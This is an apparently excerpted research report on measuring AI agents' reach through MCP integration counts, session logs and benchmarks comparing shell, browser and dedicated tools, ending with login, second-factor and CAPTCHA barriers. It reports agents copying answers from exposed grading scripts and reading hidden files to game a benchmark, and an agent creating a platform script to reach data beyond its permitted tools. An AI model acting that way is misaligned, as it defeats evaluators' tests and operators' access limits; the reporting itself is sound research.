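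It is therefore fair to say that agents can access and operate any software a person can use, except interfaces that move or need continuous watching. They are much less reliable at finishing long workflows alone, since even the most favourable full-completion score, Fable 5.1's 41.7%, leaves more than half of them incomplete. Whether access or completion matters more depends on why someone is measuring reach. Replacing an accounts clerk means finishing long workflows day after day. Changing the bank details on one supplier's record takes a few clicks in a program that is already open, which is much closer to the two-minute tasks where Claude Fable 5 succeeded 86% of the time.

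## What do counts of integrations capture, and what do they miss?

The 1990s stock program will probably never appear in a list of integrations, though an agent can operate it through its screen. Such lists are still useful. Stein's March 2026 study of MCP tools explains its method in enough detail to check, and its data show several of the problems with counting.

### Making the list

Stein collected MCP servers mainly from GitHub and Smithery, a registry about ten times the size of the official one. The GitHub search covered every project with at least one star (a kind of public bookmark) and the words "mcp server" in its name, description, tags or README. Stein checked coverage against two well-known lists of servers. Every server Stein kept from those lists had also turned up on GitHub or Smithery.

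This produced 73,338 candidates. Many were documentation or unrelated code, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each entry and removed them, along with servers whose descriptions didn't clearly define any tools. That left 19,388 servers, about a quarter of the candidates, with 177,436 tools. The tool count is based on the servers' written descriptions, so it leaves out undocumented tools and could include documented tools that no longer work.

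The same model then labelled each tool as perception, reasoning or action, and each server as narrow-purpose or general-purpose. It also matched tools to O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. To check the labels, Stein had people with graduate degrees in machine learning label samples of 100. They agreed with the model 81% of the time on perception, reasoning and action, but only 72% of the time on generality, the label that matters most here. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.7 for the first label and 0.3 for the second.

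A list of tools doesn't show whether anyone uses them, so the study also collected monthly downloads from npm and PyPI, the main sites for installing JavaScript and Python packages. Only 3,854 of the servers had matching download records. Downloads are also a rough measure of use. A developer who sets up a new virtual machine every morning might download the same browser server each time, even if the agent never opens a page. The figures exclude people who switch on a ready-made connector in Claude's chat app or connect to GitHub's hosted version of its server. Stein warns that the downloads might mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

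### What a count can show early

The number of public tools rose from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,436 in February 2026, and monthly downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million. The January tool count is approximate because Stein dated tools by when their server was created but read the older servers' descriptions in October 2025, so some of the tools counted may have been added after January. The increase would still be large even if that count needed a big correction.

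Public lists can also give early warning, as they did with the unofficial Google Calendar server that appeared months before the big chatbots' own calendar tools. Stein's second, higher-stakes example is a server for Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, which appeared on GitHub in January 2025 and gave agents access to a wallet. An official server followed in April, and in the middle of the year a company announced a wallet for agents on its website. Interviews and surveys of regulated firms had not yet detected such wallets when Stein wrote.

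The UK AI Security Institute tried the method with the Bank of England. The number of public servers that could execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, and many of the new ones were built for cryptocurrency. Counting suits this case because a tool for sending cryptocurrency has one obvious use, which a regulator can see from its description. The regulator can then decide which firms to question, or whose usage data to request.

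Counts also reflect what developers think agents are ready to do. *Automation’s Early Footprint* (2026), a larger study from the AI company Cohere, compared published tools with an established estimate of which job tasks a language model could speed up. Across 178 occupations, the correlation between that estimate and the number of matching tools was 0.54. Experts' views of what AI could do also predicted which tasks received tools, while workers' views of what they wanted automated did not. This is reasonable evidence that the number of tools partly reflects technical feasibility. But developers may be wrong about which tasks are ready for automation, and other people may never install their tools.

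### Where the downloads go

General-purpose servers account for 14.3% of the tools in Stein's dataset but 45.4% of the downloads. Their monthly share of downloads grew from 41% to 50% over the 16 months, while their share of published servers stayed at about 21%, so the shift towards general-purpose tools would not be visible from the number of servers alone. Browser automation and other computer use drove much of the growth, and 94% of general-purpose downloads involved tools that can act as well as read.

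Counting tools makes general-purpose software look even less important than counting servers does. The shares imply that general-purpose servers average about six tools each and narrow ones about ten. A server that runs shell commands can do a great deal with one tool, while an accounting server may need separate tools for invoices, refunds and customers.

The download figures for tools depend on the assumption that each installation of a server equals one use of every tool on it. Suppose a hundred people install a browser server with 21 tools, the number Playwright MCP had in late 2025, and another hundred install a server with a single tool for sending email. The method records 2,100 uses of browser tools and 100 uses of the email tool. It would record the same figures even if agents used the email tool all day and never used the browser tools. Software and IT tools account for 90% of downloads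 when Stein counts servers and 94% when each download is counted once for every tool on the server. The four-point difference matters little here, but the share of a category dominated by one server with many tools could change a lot.

Downloads are also concentrated in a few servers. On npm, 13 servers received 79.3% of all downloads, and on PyPI the top 13 received 42.9%. If the model misclassified one of those servers, the general-purpose share could move by several points, and people and the model agreed less often on generality than on any other label. Stein acknowledges that misclassifying a few popular servers could affect the results. The safer conclusion is that general-purpose servers receive roughly half of downloads, several times their share of tools.

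This matters for the early-warning argument because a download of a browser server doesn't show which websites the agent will visit. A regulator could see those downloads double without learning whether agents had started paying invoices or were reading the news. Stein says the method can measure how common general-purpose tools are but can't meaningfully classify what agents do with them, and that if the trend continues, tracking tools will reveal less and less about individual sectors.

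Stein also warns about agents that write their own tools. The share of new MCP servers with signs of AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. The true share is probably higher, since the detection method mostly looks for labels and files that coding agents leave in a project's history. Stein expects easier tool-making to have two opposing effects. It could fill the public lists with more tools, but it could also shrink them if agents write what they need for one job and never publish it. The cookie-reading tool that Claude wrote for Zechner is an example of the second effect. If agents routinely build tools this way, Stein says, the method of counting public tools "will cease to be useful".

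### One API, two tools or thousands

A count of integrations can depend more on how developers package a capability than on the capability itself. It misses the shell built into Codex but includes Desktop Commander, Stein's example of a general-purpose server, even though both let an agent run any shell command. If a developer replaced Desktop Commander with Codex's own shell, the agent might still be able to reach everything it could before, but the count of installed integrations would fall by one.

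The count similarly doesn't show how many sites an agent reaches through a browser server. Playwright MCP counts as one server, or 21 tools, whether the agent uses it to check one weather site or to work through fifty supplier portals. Dedicated integrations for those fifty portals would add fifty servers to the count.

Carey's *Code Mode* describes a more extreme case at Cloudflare, a company that protects and hosts websites. Its API has more than 2,500 endpoints, which are addresses that each handle one kind of request. Cloudflare first published a separate MCP server for each product, each with a fixed set of tools, but couldn't keep up with the API that way. A single server with a tool for every endpoint would need 1.17 million tokens of descriptions, more than the most advanced models could hold in their context when Carey wrote.

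Cloudflare's replacement has two tools, `search` and `execute`, whose descriptions take about 1,000 tokens. In Carey's example, a user asks an agent to protect a website from attacks that flood it with traffic. The agent writes a few lines of JavaScript and passes them to `search`, which runs them against a description of the whole API and returns ten relevant endpoints. A second search shows which settings one of them accepts. The agent then writes code for `execute`, which checks which rules the site already has and fetches their details. The job takes four tool calls, and the full description of the API never enters the model's context.

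So the same API could add either two tools or more than 2,500 to a count. Sorting tools by generality wouldn't remove the difference, because Stein's scheme would presumably class both versions as narrow-purpose, since each connects to one company's service. When Cloudflare launches another product, the two existing tools cover it automatically, so agents can do more while the count stays the same. If many companies adopt this design, the number of published tools could fall while agents gain access to more.

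Permissions don't depend on packaging in the same way that integration counts do. When users connect an agent to Cloudflare's server, they choose which permissions to grant, and those limits apply to whatever code the agent writes.

### Tools that nobody uses

Counts can overstate reach too. The least popular 90% of npm servers share 6.9% of downloads. Companies' official servers provide 8,469 of Stein's 177,436 tools but received 45 million of the 78 million downloads. Some unpopular servers may matter a great deal to a few people, and some run remotely, so they don't need downloading. But most of the public tools probably don't have many regular users.

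Many tools also duplicate one another. Cohere found more than a thousand that matched the same O*NET task for graphic designers, which is to use software to generate images. After the first few made image generation available to agents, each additional tool may be cheaper or better but adds almost nothing to the range of things agents can do.

Cohere's total shows how much a count depends on where researchers look. In May 2026, Cohere collected 696,291 tools from 123,069 servers across seven public directories, after removing duplicate listings. That is nearly four times as many tools as Stein had counted three months earlier, and more than six times as many servers. New servers account for some of the difference, but Cohere also used more directories. The servers in Cohere's data average five to six tools each, compared with about nine in Stein's, perhaps because Stein left out servers without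 a star or a clear description of their tools.

Even Cohere's collection is incomplete. It contains 85% of the 56,053 servers in MCPZoo, an earlier collection. If the two were independent samples of the same population, that overlap would imply about 145,000 public servers. That assumption is doubtful because well-known servers tend to appear in every directory, and some of the MCPZoo servers missing from Cohere's collection may have gone offline. Cohere's total, like Stein's, leaves out private servers.

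The count depends even more on what qualifies as a useful tool. Cohere used a language model to classify whether each tool could carry out an occupational task from start to finish, rather than inform a person or handle one step. Only about 18,000 of the 696,000 tools, or 2.6%, met that standard. Most of the other work-related tools do something smaller than an O*NET task or combine parts of several. A substantial share of the whole collection is for running agents, for example by managing their sessions or helping them find other agents.

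Cohere also found no tools for 419 of 923 US occupations, and concluded that for many jobs "no one is building anything yet". That is a fair description of dedicated tools in public directories, but a poor guide to which jobs agents can affect. The matched tools cover only about 15% of the O*NET tasks that people could do with software. Agents may be able to do some of the rest through a browser, just as they fill in expense claims and visa applications in the computer-use benchmarks. Many of the occupations without tools are presumably physical jobs that a browser wouldn't help with, but for office jobs, a missing integration is weak evidence that agents can't do the work.

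### What agents call in real sessions

Records of agents at work avoid some of these problems because they show which tools the agents called. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected nearly 18,000 coding sessions from public GitHub projects. The developers had installed a program from the company Entire that saves each session alongside the code it produced. By September 2026, the dataset contained almost two million tool calls.

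| Kind of tool call in SWE-chat | Calls | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Shell: file commands | 245,291 | 12.3% |
| Shell: `git` and `gh` | 208,746 | 10.5% |
| Shell: building and running programs | 117,014 | 5.9% |
| Shell: network programs such as `curl` and `ssh` | 31,556 | 1.6% |
| Shell: other commands | 313,837 | 15.7% |
| Built-in tools for reading, editing and writing files | 619,913 | 31.0% |
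| MCP tools | 27,327 | 1.4% |
| Built-in web search and page fetching | 6,979 | 0.3% |
| Everything else, including text search and calls to other agents | 425,895 | 21.3% |

The five shell rows add up to 45.9% of all calls, so agents used the shell about 34 times for every call to an MCP tool. A list of the MCP servers these developers had installed would therefore cover only about 1.4% of the agents' calls.

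A second dataset shows a similar pattern. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) recorded how 43 developers, themselves included, used Claude Code and Codex in their daily work over about eight months. Their first release had 432,510 tool calls. The project's website, SyFI TraceLab, now reports 743,819, of which 423,280 (56.9%) launched shell commands. Those commands ran 1,235 different programs. For each agent, the three most used tools accounted for about 85% of calls. The remaining 15% went to all other tools, including MCP tools.

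Counts of integrations miss less of what agents affect than the number of shell commands would suggest, because most of those commands affect very little outside the machine. In SyFI TraceLab's data, five programs for searching text or printing part of a file account for about a third of all program runs. Another 18% are `echo`, which agents mostly use to print labels and progress messages. An agent might search a project's files forty times before fixing a bug, for example, without any of those shell calls contacting another system.

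The count of 1,235 different programs doesn't measure the number of outside systems, which could be higher or lower. A Python script counts as one program in this data, whether it adds up a column of figures or sends requests to a dozen companies. In an earlier inventory from the project, 351 common names covered 99% of program runs. The other 693 names included programs specific to one project and `modal`, which belongs to a cloud-computing service.

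Calls also differ in how much they do. One MCP call can create a pull request, while an agent using the shell might check the changes, push the branch and then run `gh`, either in separate calls or in one combined command. In TraceLab, Claude's shell calls ran an average of 5.6 programs each, and Codex's ran 1.5. Codex made many more shell calls, but Claude ran more than twice as many programs in total. A ratio of shell calls to MCP calls therefore depends partly on how many programs the model tends to run per call.

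### How often the shell reaches another system

A fairer test would compare only the calls that contact something outside the machine, which can be done roughly with the SWE-chat data. Programs made for network use, including `curl` and `ssh`, account for 31,556 calls, slightly more than the 27,327 MCP calls. Adding every `git` and `gh` call raises the total to 240,302, or about nine for each MCP call. That total is too high because many `git` commands only inspect or save changes on the developer's own machine. The 31,556 figure is also inexact because programmers often use `curl` to test a program running on the same computer.

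Other rows of the table also include commands that can contact outside systems. The row for building programs includes `npm`, which can download packages, and the row for other commands includes `gcloud`, which controls Google's cloud services. The categories also contain words such as `cd`, `for` and `set`, which suggests that Baumann and colleagues labelled each command by its first word. If so, a command that moved to a folder and then ran `curl` would count as file work. MCP calls don't always reach outside systems either, since some MCP servers only work with local files. SWE-chat therefore supports, at most, the claim that agents probably contact other systems through the shell at least about as often as through MCP.

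Even a precise figure wouldn't show how much reach a count misses. When an agent opens a pull request with `gh` in the shell, a count of integrations misses the action but already includes GitHub. When an agent uses `ssh` to restart a company's own server, there may be no public integration to count. To measure the gap, a researcher would have to list the services that agents contacted through the shell and check which ones have an integration. They couldn't do this with TraceLab's public data, because the project removes the details of each command for privacy, but they could try it with SWE-chat, which keeps shell commands.

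A tool's share of calls is also a poor guide to its importance. Baumann and colleagues found that agents usually start a task by reading and searching. When a turn ends without an interruption, the last tool call is most often a `git` or `gh` command, which may save the work or send it to GitHub. An agent might make fifty harmless calls and then one that publishes a change to every user of a program. Similarly, an MCP tool that sends one payment could matter more than a day of file searches, even though it adds only one call to the count.

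### Programmers and everyone else

Everyone in these datasets uses coding agents, which come with a shell and are meant to run commands, so high shell use is partly a result of whom the researchers studied. SWE-chat covers only developers who work on public projects and chose to share their sessions. About 16% of its sessions come from Entire's own project, and about 69% come from Claude Code. An agent inside a large company might make more use of MCP servers for private documents, customer records or support tickets. An assistant for office workers might have no shell at all.

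SWE-chat can also miss sessions, because a session is never saved to the project if the developer abandons everything the agent wrote. This probably inflates the agents' success rate more than it changes the mix of tools, but failed attempts to use an unfamiliar integration would be among the sessions most likely to be missing.

*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger group, 3.2 million users of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. Its sample, from June 2026, includes 13 million sessions and 761 million model calls. Vaughan's summary of the study, *87% Agent, 13% Human*, gives 13.5 million sessions from a single week, with 774.7 million tool calls. These second-hand details need some caution, because Vaughan's figure for prompt tokens is less than half the total number of tokens in the study's abstract, though prompts make up nearly all the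 tokens in such sessions.

According to Vaughan, the researchers sorted users into five groups by behaviour. Readers made up 41.7%, coders 30.4% and terminal users 11.0%, while 9.2% ran long loops with many tool calls and 7.6% only chatted. This suggests that the researchers in TraceLab may rely on the shell more than ordinary programmers do. But these are shares of users, and a coder's agent may still run many commands, so the 11.0% isn't comparable with the 45.9% of calls in SWE-chat or the 56.9% in TraceLab.

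Vaughan also reports that the Copilot calls went through more than 45 different tools. Public directories list hundreds of thousands, so a few dozen tools may account for a large amount of agent activity. But the number depends on how the researchers grouped the tools. SyFI TraceLab, for instance, counts all MCP tools as a single category, so a thousand integrations would appear as one.

An agent can have an integration installed during a session without using it. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 pull requests by a cloud-based version of Copilot. In the paper's main example, Copilot starts the GitHub and Playwright MCP servers before looking at the task, then opens the project's files and begins exploring them with shell commands. A list of that session's servers would include both, whether or not Copilot ever called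 them.

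## When agents have both a shell and dedicated tools, which works better?

Session records show that coding agents call the shell far more often than MCP tools, but not which gets better results. If agents failed at most jobs they tried through a shell or browser but succeeded with dedicated tools, they could still reach systems that lack an integration but would rarely get work done in them. The number of integrations would then still be a useful guide to what agents get done. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 test which works better by giving the same models the same tasks with different tools.

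### Office work with five sets of tools

*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers mostly at Microsoft, is the most direct test. It uses two benchmarks of office work. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company with its own GitLab server, file storage, chat and project tracker, and GPT-5 plays the coworkers. One of its 174 tasks is to screen résumés from the file storage against hiring requirements in the chat. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, such as reviewing a contract or calculating a valuation in a spreadsheet.

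The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In one set-up, they had only dedicated tools, such as `gitlab_create_issue`. In another, they called the same tools from a restricted Python program, which could loop over them but had no other way to act. The other set-ups gave them Bash alone, Bash with the dedicated tools, or Bash with a folder where they could save scripts for later tasks. The table gives average scores, which include partial credit, with thousands of tokens per task in brackets.

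| Tools | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dedicated tools | 44.9% (945) | 45.3% (465) | 41.1% (397) | 39.8% (328) |
| Dedicated tools, called from a program | 52.9% (406) | 45.1% (242) | 40.1% (337) | 37.8% (256) |
| Bash and dedicated tools | 67.2% (569) | 66.3% (508) | 47.2% (396) | 45.5% (257) |
| Bash | 69.4% (264) | 67.1% (377) | 48.5% (215) | 44.6% (176) |
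| Bash and saved scripts | 67.1% (249) | 66.4% (436) | 46.9% (237) | 45.9% (228) |

Agents with only Bash scored 22 to 25 points higher than agents with only dedicated tools on TheAgentCompany and 5 to 7 points higher on APEX-Agents, and they used 19% to 72% fewer tokens. On TheAgentCompany, switching Opus 4.8 from dedicated tools to Bash cut the estimated cost per task from $1.20 to $0.37 and raised the share of tasks it solved completely from 24% to 51%.

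Giving an agent the dedicated tools as well as Bash did not detectably improve scores. Averaged over both models, the score changed by −0.6 points on TheAgentCompany and −0.2 on APEX-Agents, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly −3 to +2. A small benefit could therefore have gone undetected, but probably not one of five points. The agents did use the extra tools. On TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 typically made 11 shell calls per task with Bash alone and 6 when it had both.

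The large gap on TheAgentCompany depends partly on who wrote the tools. The benchmark had no dedicated tools, so Mak and colleagues built 60. These cover the parts of each service that the tasks involve, but an agent with a shell can also reach functions they leave out. None of the 60 tools runs a program, so an agent limited to them can edit code but can't test it. The gap was widest in software engineering, where this would matter most. APEX-Agents came with its own dedicated tools, and the gap there was much smaller. In corporate law, all five set-ups scored about the same. For ordinary document work, the gap of 5 to 7 points on APEX-Agents is probably a better guide to how a shell compares with dedicated tools than the 25-point gap on TheAgentCompany.

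The restricted program lets the model use loops and filters, which are among the usual explanations for the shell's advantage, but gives it no access beyond the catalogue. This set-up saved many tokens, but it raised the score only for Opus 4.8 on TheAgentCompany, where the score was still 16 points below Bash's. Most of the shell's lead therefore seems to come from actions the catalogue didn't allow.

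The shell also let agents take unintended shortcuts. During development, agents with Bash found the benchmark's grading scripts in a public repository and copied the answers, or read the simulated coworkers' files instead of asking the coworkers. Mak and colleagues blocked the repository and encrypted the files before the runs they report. If agents found other shortcuts that the researchers missed, the shell's scores are too high.

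The study also tested agents only on services that the shell could reach, with access arranged beforehand. It supports the claim about skill because it measures how well agents use access they already have, but it does not measure how often agents outside a laboratory have such access.

### Narrow tools and flexible ones

A second study, *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026), compared MCP tools, a browser and a terminal on 729 tasks. The tasks involve GitLab, ERPNext (a program for managing a company's orders, stock and accounts) and ServiceNow, which companies use to handle IT requests. The researchers, who work for ServiceNow, used widely used open-source MCP servers that other people had published, and didn't modify them. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed and the average cost per task.

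| Model | MCP tools | Browser | Terminal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% ($0.51) | 72.2% ($3.29) | 72.7% ($0.56) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% ($0.58) | 79.9% ($3.97) | 78.7% ($1.22) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8% ($0.23) | 73.4% ($0.43) | 73.5% ($0.19) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% ($0.11) | 68.9% ($0.69) | 77.5% ($0.09) |

The agents with MCP tools did so badly mainly because the tools they needed didn't exist. The ServiceNow server offers 83 tools, but none for ordering from the service catalogue, reading a dashboard chart or working with hardware records. Gaps like these ruled out 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks, even though ServiceNow would count as covered in a list of integrations. When an agent needed to order an iPad, it found the item but had no tool to order it, so it created a support ticket instead.

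Bechard and colleagues then looked only at the 444 tasks that all three kinds of agent could in principle do. Agents with MCP tools completed 52% to 60% of these, and agents with a terminal completed 73% to 79%. Some of the remaining difference comes from tools that cover an operation but not all of its options. For example, a tool for creating an incident report may accept only a handful of the dozens of fields that the API behind it accepts, so an agent using the tool can't set the rest.

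To find out whether the terminal itself mattered, the researchers gave two models no shell or files, only a single tool, `api_call`, which sends any request to one platform's API with the login already attached. The agents completed 73.5% of all 729 tasks with Sonnet 4.6 and 79.2% with Opus 4.6, about the same as with the terminal. At $0.15 and $0.25 per task, they cost less than any other set-up with those models. The API tool is itself a dedicated integration, since someone has to configure it for each platform. The tools that worked well here were the ones that gave agents the full range of the API. ERPNext's MCP server fits the same pattern. It has only seven tools, but they can create, read and update any type of record, and agents using them came much closer to the terminal's results than agents using ServiceNow's 83 tools did.

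If flexibility explains most of the difference, that difference should shrink when the shell and the dedicated tools allow exactly the same actions. Shi, Pang and Li (2026) tested this in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* by presenting the same set of actions as either MCP tools or commands in three simulated environments. Neither form was consistently better. Qwen3-14B, a small model, scored 20.1% with MCP tools and 56.7% with commands on household tasks, but scored five points higher with MCP tools on a shopping task. The scores of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest model in the study overall, never differed by more than four points between the two forms. How tools are presented can evidently matter a great deal for a weak model, but it doesn't explain a consistent advantage for the shell.

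### Browsers and screens against APIs

In tests by Bechard and colleagues, the browser agent did about as well as the terminal agent with three of the four models, but it cost two to seven times as much. It worked through Playwright MCP and used the same general tools on all three platforms.

The browser and terminal agents succeeded at different tasks. With Sonnet 4.6, the terminal agent solved 55 ServiceNow tasks that the browser agent couldn't, and the browser agent solved 51 that the terminal agent couldn't. Ten of the tasks required an administrator to act temporarily as another user. The terminal agent found what looked like the right API address and got a reply indicating success, but nothing changed because ServiceNow records the switch in the browser's cookies. The browser agent needed two clicks to switch users. Filtering a long list, however, could take 30 to 50 browser actions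 but only a few API calls.

Opus 4.6 solved 83.0% of the ServiceNow tasks when it had both the terminal and the browser, against 79.1% with only the terminal and 77.6% with only the browser. Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from having both, because it used the browser for 82% of its calls, including many jobs that suited the terminal. An agent that always picked the better of the two would have solved 89% of the tasks. What an agent can do in practice therefore depends partly on how well its model chooses among its tools.

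*MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025), an earlier study, found a clearer advantage for APIs. Its agents had to find, compare and buy products in four simulated online shops. Agents that browsed the shops' pages completed 57% of the 91 tasks, and agents that used MCP tools completed 62%. Browsing took 291 seconds per task instead of 62, and 241,000 tokens instead of 140,000. The interface may not explain the whole difference, because the MCP tools also had a better search engine, which matched products by meaning, while the browsing agents had to use the shops' ordinary search boxes. The gap in completion rates was already modest with these 2025 models. The browsing agents were slower, but they could use shops that had done nothing to accommodate them.

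On desktop software, agents that use only the screen can do better than command-line agents. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 440 tasks in 18 programs, including an audio editor and a 3D design program. The best screen-only agent completed 59.1%, while the best command-line agent completed 48.2%, even though it ran on a newer model. The command-line agents had to use packaged commands made for each program and couldn't write code to change the files directly. These commands are closer to dedicated integrations than to a general tool like a shell, and they could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks in the benchmark. When the researchers added the missing commands, success rose to 69.3%. That is an upper limit, because they knew what the checks required when they wrote the additions.

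However, screen control can still beat freer use of the command line, and it can be the most reliable option for software that people operate by eye. *OpenComputer* (2026), the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues took their tasks from, compares the two approaches on 343 tasks where the command-line agent could also use Bash and Python. The screen agents still passed more often, although the command-line agent took about half as long as the faster screen agent. In contrast, *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports that every command-line agent beat every screen agent on 45 phone tasks, but its researchers had picked tasks that favour the command line.

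### One GitHub task in seven harnesses

All of these experiments fixed the agent's tools in advance. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026), a study by four researchers at Spanish universities, also recorded which tools agents chose when they had a choice. Its one task was to find an issue in a private GitHub repository, create a branch, apply a patch, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a folder. The researchers checked the repository afterwards instead of relying on the agent's report.

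The researchers ran the task in seven harnesses with five models. In pi and Tau, the two harnesses that can't use MCP, agents with `git`, `gh` and a shell completed all eight runs in the main experiment, and 11 of 12 when the researchers repeated part of it. An MCP server is therefore unnecessary for this work, at least on a service with a command-line program as good as GitHub's.

Before the main experiment, the researchers ran an agent 21 times on a public repository with GitHub's MCP server attached and working. The agent used only the MCP tools in six runs, only the shell in six, both in six, and no tools in three. In four of the 21 runs, it sent requests directly to GitHub's web API. Telling the agent in its prompt which interface to use made little difference.

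Removing the shell's credentials made more difference than the instruction did. For the main experiment, the researchers pointed the shell at an empty settings folder, so that `gh` had no login, and let the MCP server keep its own token. The agent could still run `gh`, but GitHub would reject its requests. The researchers could examine the tool calls in 17 runs with an MCP server. In 11 of them the agent used only MCP tools, compared with 6 of 21 before the change. Of the other six, three also used shell commands, one also used a note-taking tool, and two never called an MCP tool. The instruction had left the agent several working routes to GitHub, and removing the login closed one of them. The repository had also changed from public to private, which closed another, so the login may not account for the whole difference.

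A mistake in the study showed that an agent can have an integration installed and still lack access to the service. In one harness, the settings file passed the MCP server the name of a variable instead of its token. The server started, the model received the full list of tools, and the agent called them, but GitHub refused every call. The run ended with the task partly done and no error in the record, and only the agent's closing message revealed the cause. After the researchers corrected the token, the agent completed the task in all three attempts.

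The study tested whether MCP uses more tokens than the command line, but the results were inconclusive. In 13 pairs with the same harness and model, the MCP run used between 0.43 and 29 times as many tokens as the command-line run, with a median of 0.93. Identical runs typically differed by a factor of 1.5, so nine of the 13 ratios were too close to 1 to show a clear difference. The choice of harness had a more consistent effect. With no MCP server attached, a completed run used about 15,000 tokens in pi and 411,000 in Claude Code, though the Claude Code figure comes from only two runs. The study covered only one task, and most combinations had a single run, so these ratios are a poor basis for predicting token use on other tasks.

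### The case for dedicated integrations

Companies may still have good reason to keep their integrations. Malik, Talasu and colleagues (2026) argue in *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* that the shell suits one person working on local files, and that MCP suits work that involves production data, many users or legal duties. Their paper is an analysis, not an experiment, and it compares an unrestricted shell with a well-configured MCP server, which makes the shell look worse than it has to be. In their example, an agent using a command-line program with an administrator's database password could delete every customer record, while a `query_database` tool allows only reading. But a read-only database account would protect the records just as well from an agent with a shell.

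The argument for dedicated tools is stronger when the service can't issue a login limited to what the job requires. For example, a GitHub token with the broad `repo` scope allows much more than opening pull requests, but an MCP server that offers only `create_pull_request` restricts the agent to that action, as long as the agent can't get the token some other way. The restriction also fails if the permitted tools can do more than they appear to. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, an agent that had only MCP tools used them to create a script on the platform, ran it there, and reached data that none of its tools was meant to provide. Bechard and colleagues note that this is harder to audit than a direct request.

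Dedicated integrations also make it easier to manage logins for many people. With 50 developers, a company can run one MCP server and have each person sign in, so that every call carries that person's permissions. Malik and colleagues say that doing the same with shells would require a separate container or virtual machine for each user. Haldar makes a similar distinction between personal computers and large companies in *Skills, CLIs, and MCP*. On a personal computer, the owner has already signed in to the command-line programs, so the agent can use them immediately. In a large company, one team can run the official servers while other teams build agents that connect to them, and nobody has to store passwords with each agent.

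A server can also keep a central record of who called which tool, with what arguments and what result. A shell history may show only that a script ran, so an auditor has to find the script and work out what it did. The service's own logs can fill part of this gap because they record requests however the agent sent them. A company can also send a shell agent's requests through a proxy that logs them and adds the login credentials, so the agent cannot read them. Bechard and colleagues recommend this, although their own test system left the credentials where the agent could read them.

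Many agents have no shell, so the comparison between Bash and dedicated tools doesn't apply to them. An assistant in a phone app may have a few connectors and nowhere to run a program, and a bank may forbid agents from running arbitrary code on its network. For companies whose rules require a fixed list of tools, Mak and colleagues suggest letting the model call approved tools from a restricted program. This approach used fewer tokens than separate calls in every test and usually scored about the same.

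Structured tools may also make agents more predictable. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 65 reported issues from 25 real software projects, with ten attempts at each issue. Some agents had only Bash, and others also had simple tools for searching, viewing and editing files, all of which Bash can do too. The average success rate was similar, but the agents with the extra tools were more likely to solve the same issue every time. For Qwen3Coder-30B, the weakest model, the chance of solving an issue nine times out of nine rose from 2.0% to 9.4%. For Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, consistency improved by only one to three percentage points. The extra tools were general file tools, not integrations with an outside service, so the results support structured tools more than they support MCP. Even so, a company that runs the same job every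 night may care more about consistency than about the average success rate.

### Needed, or only preferable

These advantages are reasons to prefer an integration when an agent could reach the system without one. But an agent needs an integration only if it couldn't do the job with a valid login and its other tools. The GitHub runs in pi and Tau show that agents don't need one for one common kind of work. The office benchmarks make the need doubtful for many others, because agents with only a shell did at least as well as agents that also had dedicated tools.

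An agent without a shell, browser or screen control does need integrations, so the number available is still a reasonable guide to what it can reach. A company that likes the records and permissions MCP servers provide may put its agents in this position by removing the shell and browser, or by leaving them without logins. Its agents then depend on the integrations it has approved, so the relevant count is of those, not of the hundreds of thousands of tools in public directories. Even having an integration may not be enough, since the agent that tried to order an iPad through ServiceNow's 83 tools failed.

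## What keeps an agent out of systems that people can use?

The experiments that compared shells, browsers and integrations removed most of the obstacles an agent would meet elsewhere. Mak and colleagues arranged the agents' access beforehand, and OSWorld 2.0 uses its own copies of websites, which don't block bots. The results therefore show what agents can do once they have access. A person may get access through an account, a phone, a fingerprint or a desk on the company network, and an agent may have none of these.

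### Logins and second factors

An agent without an account can see only what a website shows to everyone. The server checks for a valid session or token before it returns anything private, so an agent that is good at using web pages still can't get in without one. An agent might be able to create an account at an online shop, although many sign-up forms ask for a phone number, a payment card or an identity document. For a payroll system, the employer decides who gets an account.

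Many services also ask for a second factor, which is proof of identity besides the password. It may be a code on the user's phone, or a passkey or small hardware key, which stores a secret that never leaves the device. The site sends the device a random message, and the device signs the message after the owner touches the device or passes a fingerprint or face check. An agent with only the password has to stop and ask the user for help.

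Second-factor checks mostly happen at sign-in. Afterwards the session may stay valid for days or weeks, and an agent working in that browser can use it. Some services repeat the check before a risky step, such as adding a new payee at a bank. A user who wants the job done can approve the prompt in a few seconds, so a second factor mainly stops agents whose user is absent or unwilling. Benchmarks that supply the logins in advance can't measure how often these checks stop agents.

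### CAPTCHAs and bot detection

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as picking out the photographs that contain a bus. Current models are good at reading images, so these puzzles are presumably a weaker barrier than they used to be. Some browser agents hand the page back to the user when they encounter a CAPTCHA.

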